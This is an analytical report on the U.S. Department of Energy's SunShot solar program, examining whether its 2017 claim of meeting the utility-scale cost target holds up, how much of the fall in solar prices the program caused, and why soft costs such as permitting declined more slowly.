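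The portfolio also reflected the staff's early belief that silicon would never be cheap enough. One 2011 program gave 23 awards for new kinds of solar cell, including one to a project that aimed for just 10% efficiency with cells made from iron pyrite. The dollar-per-watt target didn't require such research, and would have been a reason to spend less on alternatives if the staff had expected silicon to get as cheap as it did.

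### American factories

The manufacturing money is the hardest to explain by the target alone. The competitive programs SunShot listed for 2011 total about $376 million. The largest, the Photovoltaics Manufacturing Initiative, was meant to strengthen American manufacturers and their suppliers, and made three awards totaling $114.8 million. Another program, Scaling Up Nascent PV at Home, provided $34.6 million to help three companies scale up production in the United States. Together the two programs made up 40% of the total.

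The department had opened the call for the larger program in April 2010, ten months before Chu launched SunShot, so the dollar-per-watt target can't have been the reason for it. Part of the money apparently went to SEMATECH, which the 2012 slides list as a partner in a manufacturing hub on the East Coast. So the department was paying the chipmakers' consortium to help solar companies work together, although its staff had expressed doubt in the white paper that the companies would do so.

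Other early money came through older programs. Of the first $27 million in SunShot awards, $7 million went through a program for start-ups that dated from 2007, according to *SunShot initiative targets grid-parity PV by 2020* (2011). The department had also set a price-based goal before. Its previous program, the Solar America Initiative, aimed to make solar competitive by 2015, as noted in PV Tech's *U.S. Energy Dept. doles out $17.6 million to six companies*.

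Research on manufacturing can make solar cheaper. One of SunShot's first awards, for $3 million, went to 1366 Technologies, a Massachusetts company developing a way to make silicon wafers without sawing them from a block. But a cheaper wafer helps meet a price target wherever the factory is. The department said openly that it wanted the factories in the United States to create jobs and compete with China. When its renewables office considered any new program, one of the five questions it asked was whether the money would bring lasting economic benefit to the country.

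These reasons seem to have become more important as panels got cheaper. The price of a silicon module fell from $1.68 to $1.03 per watt between the end of 2010 and the end of 2011, while the American share of the market fell from 6% to about 4%. By the end of 2013, modules were within 11 cents of their target. The department then asked Congress for $23 million more for manufacturing in 2015, the largest increase of any budget line, and less than $3 million more for soft costs.

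## Was the target really met in 2017?

On 12 September 2017, at the Solar Power International trade conference, the Department of Energy announced that the solar industry had reached SunShot's 2020 target for large plants three years early. *Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal* (2017) gives the average price of electricity from these plants as 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Officials said the solar office would shift more attention to grid reliability, and they offered up to $82 million for early-stage research.

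The evidence was a cost benchmark that the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) released the same day. Fu, Feldman and colleagues (2017) estimated in *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark* that a large plant with fixed panels cost $1.03 per watt in the first quarter of 2017. That was 29% less than a year earlier, with both figures in 2017 dollars.

The word "price" in the announcement is a little misleading, because the laboratory modelled what a plant should cost rather than averaging what buyers paid. The department's claim passes most tests for the modelled plant. But the typical plant completed in 2017 cost about 50% more per watt, and real plants took roughly another year to catch up.

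### Building a plant on paper

Fu and colleagues added up the cost of a 100-megawatt plant item by item. They priced the module at 35 cents per watt, the spot price in March 2017, and the inverter at 6 cents. They then added racks, wiring, non-union wages, permits, land, sales tax, a short power line to the grid, overhead, 3% for unexpected costs and 5% for profit. They did this for each state and averaged the results, giving more weight to states that had installed more solar in 2016.

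SunShot's target was set in 2010 dollars. Inflation had raised prices by 12 to 14% by 2017, depending on which of the laboratory's tables one uses, so the $1 target was equivalent to about $1.14 in 2017 dollars. The fixed plant cost $1.03, comfortably below that. A plant with trackers, which turn the panels to follow the sun, cost $1.11 and only just met the target. Both plants would have missed it without the adjustment for inflation, because both cost more than $1.

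The tracking plant's costs were divided differently from what the department had planned. The next table compares them with the department's original breakdown of the $1-per-watt target, in 2010 dollars per watt.

| Part | Target | Tracking plant, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Module | $0.50 | $0.31 |
| Power electronics | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Balance of system | $0.40 | $0.61 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.97 |

Balance-of-system costs were still about 50% over their share of the target, and very low module prices made up the difference. Those prices may not have been sustainable. They had fallen 46% in a year because of a worldwide imbalance between supply and demand. Fu and colleagues separately estimated that modules cost about 35 cents per watt to make, roughly their selling price, which would have left manufacturers almost no profit. If module prices had gone back up by 4 cents per watt, the tracking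 plant would have missed the target.

The low costs lasted into 2018. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Solar fair market values* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that large tracking plants cost a little over $1 per watt in the first quarter and a little under $1 in the second.

### Is it really 6 cents?

The announcement was about cents per kilowatt-hour, which depends partly on the type of plant. The laboratory's main LCOE series follows fixed plants from 2010 to 2015, then switches in 2016 to tracking plants, which cost more to build but produce more electricity. The switch was reasonable because trackers' share of new large plants had risen from 39% in 2014 to 80% in 2016, but it also made progress look faster. For a plant in Kansas City, the series falls from 10.2 cents in 2015 to 5.6 cents in 2017. If it had stayed with fixed plants, it would have ended at 6.1 cents.

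The laboratory used Kansas City because SunShot treated its sunshine as the national average. The next table gives the unsubsidized LCOE for both designs in three cities, in cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Plant in 2017 | In 2017 cents | In 2010 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking, Phoenix | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Tracking, Kansas City (official figure) | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Tracking, New York | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Fixed, Phoenix | 5.0 | 4.5 |
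| Fixed, Kansas City | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Fixed, New York | 6.6 | 5.9 |

Every plant in the table meets the target if costs are converted to 2010 cents. The department applied a stricter test, comparing the 2017 figure with an unadjusted 6 cents, because wholesale electricity prices had been flat or falling since 2010. Adjusting for inflation would have raised the target to about 6.7 cents, and the switch to trackers would not have changed whether it was met.

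Cheaper financing helped too. For 2010, Fu and colleagues assumed that investors in a large plant wanted a 7.4% return after inflation and that lenders charged 5.5% interest. For 2017 they assumed 6.3% and 4.5%, with more of the money coming from lenders. A rough calculation with the LCOE formula, leaving out taxes, suggests that the 2010 terms would have added about 0.7 cents to the 2017 cost in Kansas City. That would bring it to 6.3 cents in 2017 money, or 5.6 cents in 2010 money, which still meets the target after adjusting for inflation.

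The laboratory's prices are adjusted for inflation. The claim that the target was met is weaker if 6 cents means a fixed price not adjusted for inflation, as the 8.6% discount rate behind the original target may imply. Fu and colleagues calculated both kinds of price for a dozen other places, and the fixed price is about 28% higher in each. The same difference would make the Kansas City price about 7.2 cents, or 6.4 cents in 2010 dollars. The laboratory did use the same method for every year in its series.

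### A bigger plant and a missing markup

The department's 2010 cost model for a large plant assumed 20 megawatts, while the 2017 benchmark assumed 100. Bigger plants cost less per watt because developers buy in bulk and spread their overhead over more watts. In 2015, the average new fixed plant was 29 megawatts and the average new tracking plant was 37. For plants of those sizes, the laboratory's model gives costs of $1.17 and $1.25 per watt, both above the inflation-adjusted target of $1.14.

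The 6-cent target leaves slightly more margin. At $1.25 per watt, electricity from a tracking plant in Kansas City would cost about 6.1 cents, or 5.5 cents in 2010 dollars.

The benchmark also leaves out part of the developer's profit. It includes the 5% margin, but not the fee or markup that a developer often adds when selling a finished plant. Fu and colleagues excluded this because it varies with local electricity rates, incentives and competition. A markup of more than 3 cents per watt would have put the tracking plant over the target, and the fixed plant would have missed it with a markup of more than 11 cents.

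### What did real plants cost?

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collect the prices of plants that developers have actually built. *Empirical Trends in Project Technology, Cost, Performance, and PPA Pricing* (Bolinger and Seel, 2018) reports a median price of $2.0 per watt for 76 large plants completed in 2017, about half of that year's total.

That is about twice the benchmark, partly because most of Bolinger and Seel's prices are per watt of alternating current. Panels rarely reach their full rated output, so developers install about 1.3 watts of panels for each watt the inverter can deliver. Dividing the same cost by the inverter's smaller capacity gives a higher price per watt. In direct current, the unit of SunShot's target, the median was $1.6 per watt, and only a fifth of the plants cost $1.3 or less.

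Bolinger and Seel compared these prices with several versions of the NREL model. The figures in the next table are in 2017 dollars per watt of direct current.

| | Fixed | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Target, adjusted for inflation | $1.14 | $1.14 |
| Model, 100 megawatts, non-union labor | $1.03 | $1.11 |
| Model, 25 megawatts, non-union labor | $1.18 | $1.28 |
| Model, 25 megawatts, union labor | $1.32 | $1.44 |
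| Median plant completed in 2017 | $1.58 | $1.52 |

Plant size and wages explain much of the gap, though only some of the real plants used union labor. Some of the rest is probably the developer's markup, since many of the real prices are what buyers paid for finished plants. Plants finished in 2017 also often contained modules bought at older, higher prices, because a developer may agree on a price years before the plant is complete.

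Solar plants with tracking built in 2017 cost almost exactly the $1.54 per watt that NREL had modelled for 2016. At that price, NREL estimated that electricity from such a plant in Kansas City would cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Contracts for solar power give a slightly better result. Plants that opened in 2017 sold their electricity for an average of about 4.9 cents, but they also received a 30% federal tax credit. Bolinger and Seel estimated that prices would be 20 to 40% higher without it, depending on how the owner raised money, which gives 5.9 to 6.9 cents. Contracts signed in 2017, mostly for plants that would open later, averaged 4.1 cents, or 4.9 to 5.7 without the credit.

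*Utility-Scale Solar* (2019), the next edition of the Berkeley Lab report, gives a median of $1.2 per watt of direct current for plants completed in 2018, which is within about 5 cents of the target after adjusting for inflation. The median unsubsidized LCOE was 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. So the department announced its success about a year too soon for the typical plant, but the typical plant still met the 6-cent target well before 2020.

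### Rooftops and solar thermal

The targets for commercial and home systems were much further from being met. In September 2017 the U.S. Department of Energy put their electricity at 11 and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, respectively. The 2020 targets were 8 and 10 cents, which were the earlier targets of 7 and 9 cents adjusted for inflation. The department had not made this adjustment for large plants.

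Fu and colleagues described home systems as 86% of the way to their target and commercial systems as 89%, measured from 2010 costs. The cost of electricity from a home system had fallen from 52 cents to 16, which is 86% of the fall needed to reach 10. This makes the target sound closer than it was, because 16 cents is still 60% more than 10.

To hit 10 cents by 2020, home systems would have had to get 14% cheaper every year, but they had become only 6% cheaper in the previous year. Commercial systems seemed to have a better chance, because they needed to get 12% cheaper every year and had just become 13% cheaper.

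Actual rooftop prices were also higher than the modelled ones. The laboratory's model home system cost $2.80 per watt, while the median price customers paid in 2017 was $3.70, according to Berkeley Lab figures in Greentech Media's *Tracking Residential PV Prices Across Reports*. Berkeley Lab (2019) found that rooftop prices kept falling by 5 to 7% a year. At that rate, both home and commercial systems almost certainly missed their 2020 targets. A home system would have cost $3.00 to $3.20 per watt in 2020, compared with a target of about $1.70 in 2017 dollars. Commercial systems above 500 kilowatts cost $2.20 per watt in 2017 and would have cost about $1.80 to $1.90 in 2020, compared with a target of about $1.40.

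Bolinger and Seel found that no company had completed a large solar thermal plant in the United States since 2015, and that none was under construction or officially announced in 2017. Prices had shown no clear decline since 2007. The most recent plant, Crescent Dunes in Nevada, cost $9.14 per watt with 10 hours of heat storage, while SunShot's target was about $4.10 in 2017 dollars with 14 hours. Crescent Dunes was also out of service for the first half of 2017 because a molten salt tank leaked. With no new plants on the way, the American industry had no realistic chance of selling solar thermal power at 6 cents by 2020.

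### Who did the measuring?

People could disagree about whether the industry had reached a dollar per watt, even though that is about as definite as a research target can be. The answer depended on the size of the plant, which year's dollars were used and whether the developer's full profit counted. Some of the choices about measurement came late. The laboratory switched to plants with sun-tracking panels when the target was already close, and the department adjusted two of its three photovoltaic targets for inflation but not the third. A funder can avoid some of these arguments by writing down the exact product, the base year and the method of measurement at the start.

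NREL, which applied the method, is one of the department's own laboratories, and the solar office paid for the benchmark. NREL had also received about half of SunShot's photovoltaic research money, so it had an interest in the program looking successful. Its press release was more careful than the department's, though, and said that the results "suggest" that the industry had met the target.

There is little sign that the laboratory skewed the result. It published its assumptions, including the footnote showing that a plant of average size would cost more than the headline figure. Estimates from outside the government were close to the laboratory's. The research firm BloombergNEF put fixed plants at $1.05 per watt and tracking plants at $1.13, according to Bolinger and Seel. The less favorable figures for real plants came from Berkeley Lab, another of the department's laboratories, and the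 solar office paid for that work too.

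## How much of the price fall did SunShot cause?

In the 2010 white paper, U.S. Department of Energy staff forecast that a large solar plant would cost $2.20 per watt in 2016 if the government launched no new program. SunShot began six months after the paper. By early 2017, the modelled cost of a large plant with trackers was $0.97 per watt in 2010 dollars, but the $1.23 difference does not by itself show how much SunShot lowered the cost.

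People often conflate three claims about SunShot: that the industry reached the target, that the department's program caused the price to fall, and that the numerical target itself helped by giving companies and investors a goal. The 2017 benchmark and the plants completed in 2018 are good evidence that the industry reached the target for large plants, but they don't show why it did.

### The forecast and the outcome

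The table compares the staff's forecast with the benchmark for the tracking plant, in dollars per watt.

| Part | Forecast for 2016 | Benchmark, early 2017 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.05 | $0.31 | $0.74 |
| Power electronics | $0.18 | $0.05 | $0.13 |
| Balance of system | $0.97 | $0.61 | $0.36 |
| Total | $2.20 | $0.97 | $1.23 |

Modules account for 60% of the difference. The staff predicted the efficiency of silicon modules almost exactly (17.4% by 2016, compared with about 17.5% in the 2017 benchmark), but they expected such modules to sell for three times as much as they did. They had thought ordinary silicon modules would never reach 50 cents per watt, but these sold for well under that.

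Higher efficiency explains little of the price fall. The rise from 14.4% to 17.5% alone would have cut the 2010 module price of $1.68 per watt to about $1.38. The rest of the fall came from making each module more cheaply and selling it at a lower profit.

The timing also makes it harder to credit SunShot's research for the fall in price. The module price fell by 65 cents in 2011 alone, to $1.03, and reached 61 cents by the end of 2013. Nearly half of the total fall to 2017 happened in SunShot's first year, and almost 80% in its first three. Even SunShot's faster funding calls took about half a year, so most of its research had barely started when the price dropped. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory modelled the price quoted for large plants by late 2012 at $1.92 per watt, already below the forecast for 2016. At the end of 2013, the department estimated that large plants were more than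 60% of the way to the target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Buildings' *Plummeting kWh Cost for Solar-Generated Power* (2014).

Prices had also been falling just as fast before SunShot. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Average value of photovoltaic modules, 2005-2015* shows that prices fell 44% between 2008 and 2010, from $3.49 to $1.96 per watt, and 41% over the next two years. Part of the earlier drop came from the end of a silicon shortage that had kept panels expensive from 2005 to 2008, so it isn't a perfect guide to what would have happened without SunShot. Still, there is no sign that the fall sped up when SunShot began.

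### What made the panels cheaper?

Module prices fell by about 20% each time the total capacity ever produced doubled. This correlation doesn't separate the effects of better research, bigger factories and more experienced workers, which all came along with rising production.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, tried to separate these causes by starting from the panel itself. They compared the cost of making a typical silicon module in three years: $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. In simplified form, their cost equation is:

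Cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per module × yield)

The costs in the first bracket are for one module. Factory costs include labor, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Yield is the share of output that is good enough to sell. Engineers can measure what each term depends on. The silicon cost, for example, depends on the area and thickness of the wafers, the amount of silicon wasted, and the price per kilogram.

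Many of these variables changed at once, and their effects multiply, which makes it hard to separate their contributions. If a manufacturer uses half as much silicon and pays half as much per kilogram, the silicon bill falls by 75%, and subtraction doesn't show how much of that fall to credit to each change. Logarithms solve this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, the two halvings are equal steps, so each gets half the credit.

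To find a variable's contribution, the researchers multiplied an average of the cost it affected over the period by the logarithm of the factor by which the variable had changed that cost. For example, factory costs fell from $2.33 to $0.38 per watt between 2001 and 2012, and the appropriate average of the two is about $1.08. The output of a typical factory rose 41-fold, from about 81,000 modules a year to 3.35 million. The researchers assumed that doubling a factory's output cuts these costs by 17%, so a 41-fold increase divides them by about 2.7. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so bigger factories saved about $1.08 per watt, or 36% of the total fall of $3.00.

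The next table gives the results for every variable, with the broader cause that the researchers assigned to each.

| Change | Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient modules | Research | 24% | 12% |
| Less silicon per wafer | Research | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | Research | 11% | 16% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | Half research, half scale | 22% | 14% |
| Bigger factories | Scale | 8% | 36% |
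| Cheaper silicon | Other industries before 2001, scale after | 18% | 3% |
| Fewer rejects | Learning | 7% | 7% |
| Remaining factory costs | Unassigned | −5% | 4% |

A change counted as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning if it came from repeating routine work. Scale covered larger factories and bulk buying. Adding up the shares by cause gives:

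| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, public and private | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

The figures for the whole period mostly reflect the years before 2001, because $25 of the $28 fall came then. The 2001–2012 column is more relevant to SunShot, and in those years scale contributed about as much to the fall as research did.

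Kavlak and colleagues then estimated the effect of policies that create a market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power. They reasoned that companies build big factories, gain experience and pay for their own research only if they expect customers. They assumed half of all research was private, roughly the private share of research spending. On that basis, market-creating policies caused about 60% of the fall between 1980 and 2012. Public research in all countries caused roughly 30%, according to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*. Applying the same rule to 2001–2012 gives about 75% for market-creating policies and 21% for public research.

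These percentages are uncertain. The assumed savings from larger factories come from a 1997 comparison of a 10-megawatt factory with a hypothetical 100-megawatt one. Using the low and high ends of its range of savings would put the contribution of larger factories after 2001 anywhere from about 19% to 55%. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet, a professor of public policy, attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to factory size, while Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8%. Much of the difference comes from which costs each model reduced as factories grew. Kavlak and colleagues also tested other ways of assigning changes to causes, and research and scale remained important in all of them.

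The study also covers the cost of making a module, not its price. In 2012 the average module cost $1.08 per watt to make, but modules sold for 76 to 88 cents per watt, according to the researchers' sources. That was close to the cost of making a Chinese module, 78 cents, and less than most other manufacturers could afford to charge. So SunShot also benefited from falling manufacturer profits, which this method leaves out.

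The U.S. Department of Energy's *Evaluating the Causes of Photovoltaics Cost Reduction* notes that the solar office paid for the research. This is a reason for some caution, though the results are not especially favorable to the office, since they give market policy more credit than public research. A bigger limitation is that the data end in 2012, less than two years after SunShot's launch. The study is good evidence about the trend already under way when SunShot began, but it can't measure SunShot's contribution.

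### German customers and Chinese factories

Most of the policies that created the market came from outside the United States. Nemet's summary of his book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019) traces the industry through a series of countries. American scientists made the first practical solar cell in 1954, and the U.S. government paid for research and bought panels in the 1970s. Japan began the first major rooftop subsidy in 1994, a rebate that shrank over time. Installation costs there fell by more than 65% over the next decade, according to MacroPolo.

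Germany's guaranteed price for solar electricity, which began in 2000, quadrupled the world market. German companies also developed machines that automated panel production. Chinese entrepreneurs, almost all of whom had trained in Australia, bought such machines and built factories that could make a gigawatt of panels a year, enough for ten of the plants in the 2017 benchmark.

Chinese city governments helped these companies find land and money, and investors in Western stock markets funded much of the expansion. Cheap labor gave the companies an advantage at first, but it mattered less as they automated. They spent about $30 billion on manufacturing equipment from Europe, the United States and Japan. After 2009, when the financial crisis and cuts to German subsidies threatened demand, China's central government extended billions of dollars in credit. The government introduced its own guaranteed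 price in 2011, and from 2013 China was the world's largest solar market.

For comparison, the whole U.S. solar office had a budget of $233 million in 2015 (Carr 2015). A small research grant can matter more than a large factory, but the Chinese expansion was well under way before SunShot existed, and it explains why prices fell so quickly in 2011.

Nemet interviewed 75 people in 18 countries because he thought statistical studies missed important causes, such as the movement of knowledge between countries. Interviews are good for finding these causes but not for measuring them, and he wrote that there was still no "dispositive answer" to why solar became cheap.

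American manufacturers were losing this competition. Smart Cities Dive reported that in May 2017 the panel maker Suniva asked the U.S. government to impose a minimum price of 78 cents per watt on imported panels. That was more than twice the market price and well above SunShot's 50-cent goal for modules.

### The case for federal research

The best evidence for the value of the department's solar research concerns the decades before SunShot. *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Evaluation of DOE Investment in Photovoltaic Energy Systems* (O'Connor, Loomis and Braun, 2010) covers 1975 to 2008. During the main early program, the Flat-Plate Solar Array Project of 1975 to 1985, the cost of making an American module fell from about $84 to $9.40 per watt, in 2008 dollars, and manufacturers began offering ten-year warranties, where before they had offered none.

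O'Connor and colleagues asked company executives and scientists how the technology would have developed without the department's money and expertise. From the answers, they estimated that the progress of those ten years would have taken 22, and that American modules would have cost $5.27 per watt to make in 2008 instead of $1.92. The department had spent $3.7 billion on the research. With future benefits discounted at 7% a year, each dollar returned $1.83.

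Some of the people interviewed worked for companies that had received the money, so they may have overestimated its importance. The estimate of $5.27 is also hard to take literally. It is well above the $3.49 at which modules sold in 2008, so American buyers would presumably have imported panels, unless foreign companies had also depended on American research.

Research funded by the Department of Energy contributed to later solar technology to some extent. Among the ten companies with the most solar patents worldwide, 30% of patented inventions were linked through citations to earlier work that the department had funded. A citation shows that an inventor knew of earlier work or built on it, but not that the invention would have failed without it. The National Research Council's *Meeting Global Challenges* (2012) gives a clearer example. One large manufacturer needed about 15 years of public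 support, through universities and national laboratories, to develop its cell. Later, the prospect of sales in Germany attracted private investors, and the company did much of its production in China.

Many improvements in solar panels also began in other industries. One example is the wire saw, which cuts silicon into thin wafers. Kavlak and colleagues estimated that such improvements caused up to 23% of the fall in module costs. In a follow-up study, *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025) identified 81 innovations that made solar power cheaper, most of them from outside the solar sector, according to pv magazine.

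### What can SunShot itself take credit for?

The case that SunShot lowered costs is stronger for the parts of a plant other than the module. Between the white paper's 2010 estimate and the 2017 benchmark, the cost of a large plant fell by $2.43 per watt, and $1.04 of that, or 43%, came from inverters and the balance of system. Americans build these plants and do much of the design and installation work, and SunShot paid for research on all of it.

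These savings have other explanations too. The 2017 benchmark assumed a much bigger plant. Wesoff's *SunShot $1 per Watt Solar Cost Goal* (2017) reported that foreign inverter companies and new tracker makers were competing hard on price. Better panels also reduce installation costs. MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware* reports that the doubling of module efficiency between 1980 and 2017 cut the total cost of solar systems by 17%, with about 40% of that saving in soft costs.

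SunShot also supported young companies, such as 1366 Technologies, which made wafers without sawing them. But the cheap modules of 2017 still used sawn wafers. Research like this may bring benefits later, as some of it was meant to, but it can't explain why the industry met the target three years early.

Wesoff also suggested that a different federal program might deserve more credit. The department's loan office had helped SunPower and First Solar build the first very large American solar plants by making financing cheaper. Wesoff argued that this would have given American builders experience and made private lenders more comfortable with solar, but did not estimate how large the effect was.

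An impact evaluation could settle some of these questions. It compares what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without the program, according to Resources for the Future's *Tracking and Evaluation of Research, Development, and Demonstration Programs*. No such evaluation of SunShot as a whole appears to exist. Dowd's *Summary of Seven Economic Return-on-Investment Impact Evaluation Studies* lists the economic evaluations that the department's renewables office had commissioned by January 2025. The only one on solar, by O'Connor and colleagues, covers a period that ended three years before SunShot began.

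Researchers have evaluated SolSmart, a small part of the solar office's work from the SunShot years. The program, which the office helped launch in 2016, gives advice and public recognition to local governments that make it easier to install solar. *Encouraging voluntary government action via a solar-friendly designation program* (Gao, Canfield and colleagues, 2022) compared changes in 76 participating communities with changes in 76 similar ones that had not joined. Participation was associated with 18 to 19% more solar capacity installed each month, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on soft costs. The program seems to have increased installations without making them noticeably cheaper.

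So there is little direct evidence that SunShot caused the price fall. According to TriplePundit, the department considered SunShot largely responsible for the growth of solar in the United States. The program probably lowered some costs, particularly those outside the module, but nobody has shown by how much. Cheaper modules did the most to bring the target within reach, and their prices would almost certainly have fallen steeply without SunShot.

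### Did the number itself help?

A target could lower prices even if none of the research behind it succeeded. If a tracker company believes that plants will soon cost a dollar per watt, it has a reason to design a product that fits that budget. An investor who believes the same may pay for a bigger factory. Expectations can also change much faster than research produces results, so the early timing of the price fall is weaker evidence against this effect than against an effect from research.

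The main evidence for this effect is the opinion of people in the industry. Ben Gallagher, a solar analyst at GTM Research, told Wesoff that "pure market forces", such as the growth of Chinese factories, had driven costs down. But he also thought that SunShot's signals to investors and entrepreneurs had "made the market more efficient" and helped companies and their customers tolerate more risk.

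That is plausible, especially for American developers and equipment suppliers. It is less plausible for the Chinese companies that made most of the panels, which already had German customers and strong competition to push them. By 2014 several analysts were forecasting long-term prices in line with SunShot's targets, but they could have made those forecasts by extending the existing trend. Better evidence would be a company's product plan or a lender's decision that changed in SunShot's first few years because of the dollar-per-watt goal.

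## Why did soft costs fall more slowly?

By the end of 2013, soft costs such as permits, sales calls and wages made up most of the gap between the cost of large solar plants and SunShot's target. The table shows U.S. Department of Energy figures for large plants, in 2010 dollars per watt.

| Part | 2010 | End of 2013 | 2020 goal | Progress toward goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | $1.95 | $0.61 | $0.50 | 92% |
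| Inverter | $0.29 | $0.17 | $0.10 | 63% |
| Racks, wiring and other hardware | $0.36 | $0.31 | $0.18 | 28% |
| Soft costs | $1.20 | $0.76 | $0.22 | 45% |
| Total | $3.80 | $1.85 | $1.00 | 70% |

Soft costs had to fall by 82% to meet the target but had fallen by 37%. There had been even less progress on racks and wiring, but they were a much smaller part of the total cost.

The problem was worse for homes. A home system cost $3.69 per watt at the end of 2013, and the department put soft costs at 64% of that. Soft costs alone were therefore about $2.36 per watt, more than the $1.50 target for the entire system.

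### A bigger share of a smaller bill

At large plants, soft costs fell by 44 cents per watt between 2010 and 2013, but their share of the total rose from 32% to 41% because panels got cheaper even faster. Fu and colleagues warned in their 2017 benchmark that a rising share means soft costs fell more slowly than hardware costs, not necessarily that they went up.

### What the money pays for

Permits and inspections are meant to ensure that a solar system won't start a fire or fall off the roof. In January 2012, the U.S. Department of Energy cited the 18,000 local jurisdictions that control them on a slide headed "The Problem is not the same as Hardware R&D". Requirements differed between towns, as they did between La Mirada and Oceanside in southern California, so an installer that had learned the rules in one town had to learn new ones in the next.

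Safety rules also vary by state. The 2014 edition of the national model electrical code required rooftop systems to shut off quickly, to protect firefighters from live wires. Fu and colleagues estimated that this added 12 cents per watt to a home system with a basic inverter. A laboratory can design a cheaper shutoff device, but each state decides whether to require one. At the start of 2017, 35 states used the 2014 edition, one used a newer edition, 11 used older ones and three had no statewide code.

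A solar system needs the local utility's approval to connect to the grid. The department counted more than 5,000 utilities, each applying its state's rules for connecting systems and crediting their owners for surplus power.

Installers also have to find customers and persuade them to buy. Between 11% and 33% of customers cancel after signing a contract, according to estimates cited in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024). Installers recover the cost of the wasted work by charging their remaining customers about 10 cents per watt more. Competition also affects prices, which tend to be lower where customers get more quotes, according to studies cited in *Modeling Photovoltaics Innovation and Deployment Dynamics* (Trancik, 2020).

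Even the panel costs more by the time it reaches the installer. Fu and colleagues used a factory price of 35 cents per watt and estimated that shipping, handling and other supply costs raised it to 65 cents for a national installer and 73 cents for a small one.

The cost of labor depends on how long the work takes and what the workers earn. Lower wages would bring the price closer to the target, but MIT professor Jessika Trancik told MIT News that not everyone would want to cut costs that way.

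Financing can add more than any of these. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *U.S. Distributed Solar and Storage* (2025) gives a median price of $3.50 per watt for home systems bought with cash in 2024 and $4.70 for those bought with a loan. Part of the difference is loan fees that installers include in the price. For a median-size system of 7.2 kilowatts, the difference is about $8,600.

Minh Le, SunShot's director, noted in slides from the SunShot Initiative (2014) that physicists can calculate the highest possible efficiency of a solar cell, but "there is no such limit to bureaucracy."

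### What did the department try?

The department's main effort on permits was the Rooftop Solar Challenge, which paid local governments to simplify them. By March 2014 it had 22 teams. According to Le's slides, the teams cut a week of red tape from each of 40,000 installations. But the slides don't give any reduction in price, and a shorter wait doesn't necessarily make a system cheaper.

The U.S. Department of Energy also pointed to online permits in Florida and Illinois, and to the Solarize group purchasing programs in Massachusetts and Connecticut. In a group purchase, neighbors sign up together, so an installer can win many customers with one campaign. The department said such efforts had made solar cheaper but didn't say by how much. The later SolSmart program had no clear effect on soft costs.

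Le's other examples were mostly software. One company processed rooftop data to show which buildings suited solar, so that salespeople could avoid the rest. Another let people who didn't own a home invest in solar projects with as little as $25. The department had also added soft costs to its incubator for start-ups. By January 2012, the department had put $59 million into incubator companies, which had raised $1.6 billion from private investors. By March 2014, the totals were $104 million and just over $1.7 billion. The companies had therefore raised most of the private money by early 2012, before soft-cost software could have attracted much of it.

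The department also looked to social science. In February 2012 it planned a workshop on topics such as how solar adoption spreads through social networks, and its slide on the subject cited research on the spread of obesity.

### Instant permits

The department's best-documented attempt to reduce soft costs came too late for SunShot's 2020 deadline. NREL began work on SolarAPP+, an online permit tool, in September 2019 and launched it in July 2021. A contractor enters the details of a home system, and the software checks them against the building and electrical codes. If the design complies, the contractor gets approval immediately. Local governments can use the tool for free.

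Cook and colleagues compared SolarAPP+ projects with ordinary ones in 2023. Checking an application by hand took staff 25 to 60 minutes, but the median wait was seven business days, and 13% of applicants waited more than 30. With SolarAPP+ the median wait was zero. The process from application to passed inspection took 33 business days instead of 47.5.

Faster approval didn't clearly lead to worse installations. About 35% of SolarAPP+ projects failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of other projects, but the difference came largely from Phoenix. Without Phoenix, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ projects and 26% for the others.

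Cook and colleagues did not control for differences between the two groups, so some of the time saved may reflect more efficient installers choosing the software. Their estimate that SolarAPP+ cut the cost of a home system by 2 to 13%, or $300 to $2,100, is weaker still, because they calculated it without measuring prices. They took an industry group's estimate that permitting costs 13 cents per watt directly, or about $1 with indirect costs, and assumed that a process 31% shorter would cost 31% less. But the indirect costs include learning the rules of many different towns, which an installer still has to do if most of those towns don't use the software.

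Few places adopted SolarAPP+ at first. By the end of 2023, NREL had contacted more than 1,700 local authorities, of which 97 had adopted it and 70 were piloting it. The median adopter took 505 days to get from first contact to a pilot. Another 149 had turned it down, mostly because they were satisfied with their existing systems. *Final Technical Report* (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025) describes difficulty getting into new states and problems connecting the tool to local payment systems and permit software. NREL offered communities $15,000 each to adopt the tool within a set period, but only six won the money.

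A law worked much better. More than 70 of the 97 adopters joined in the last months of 2023, largely because California had begun to require automatic permitting.

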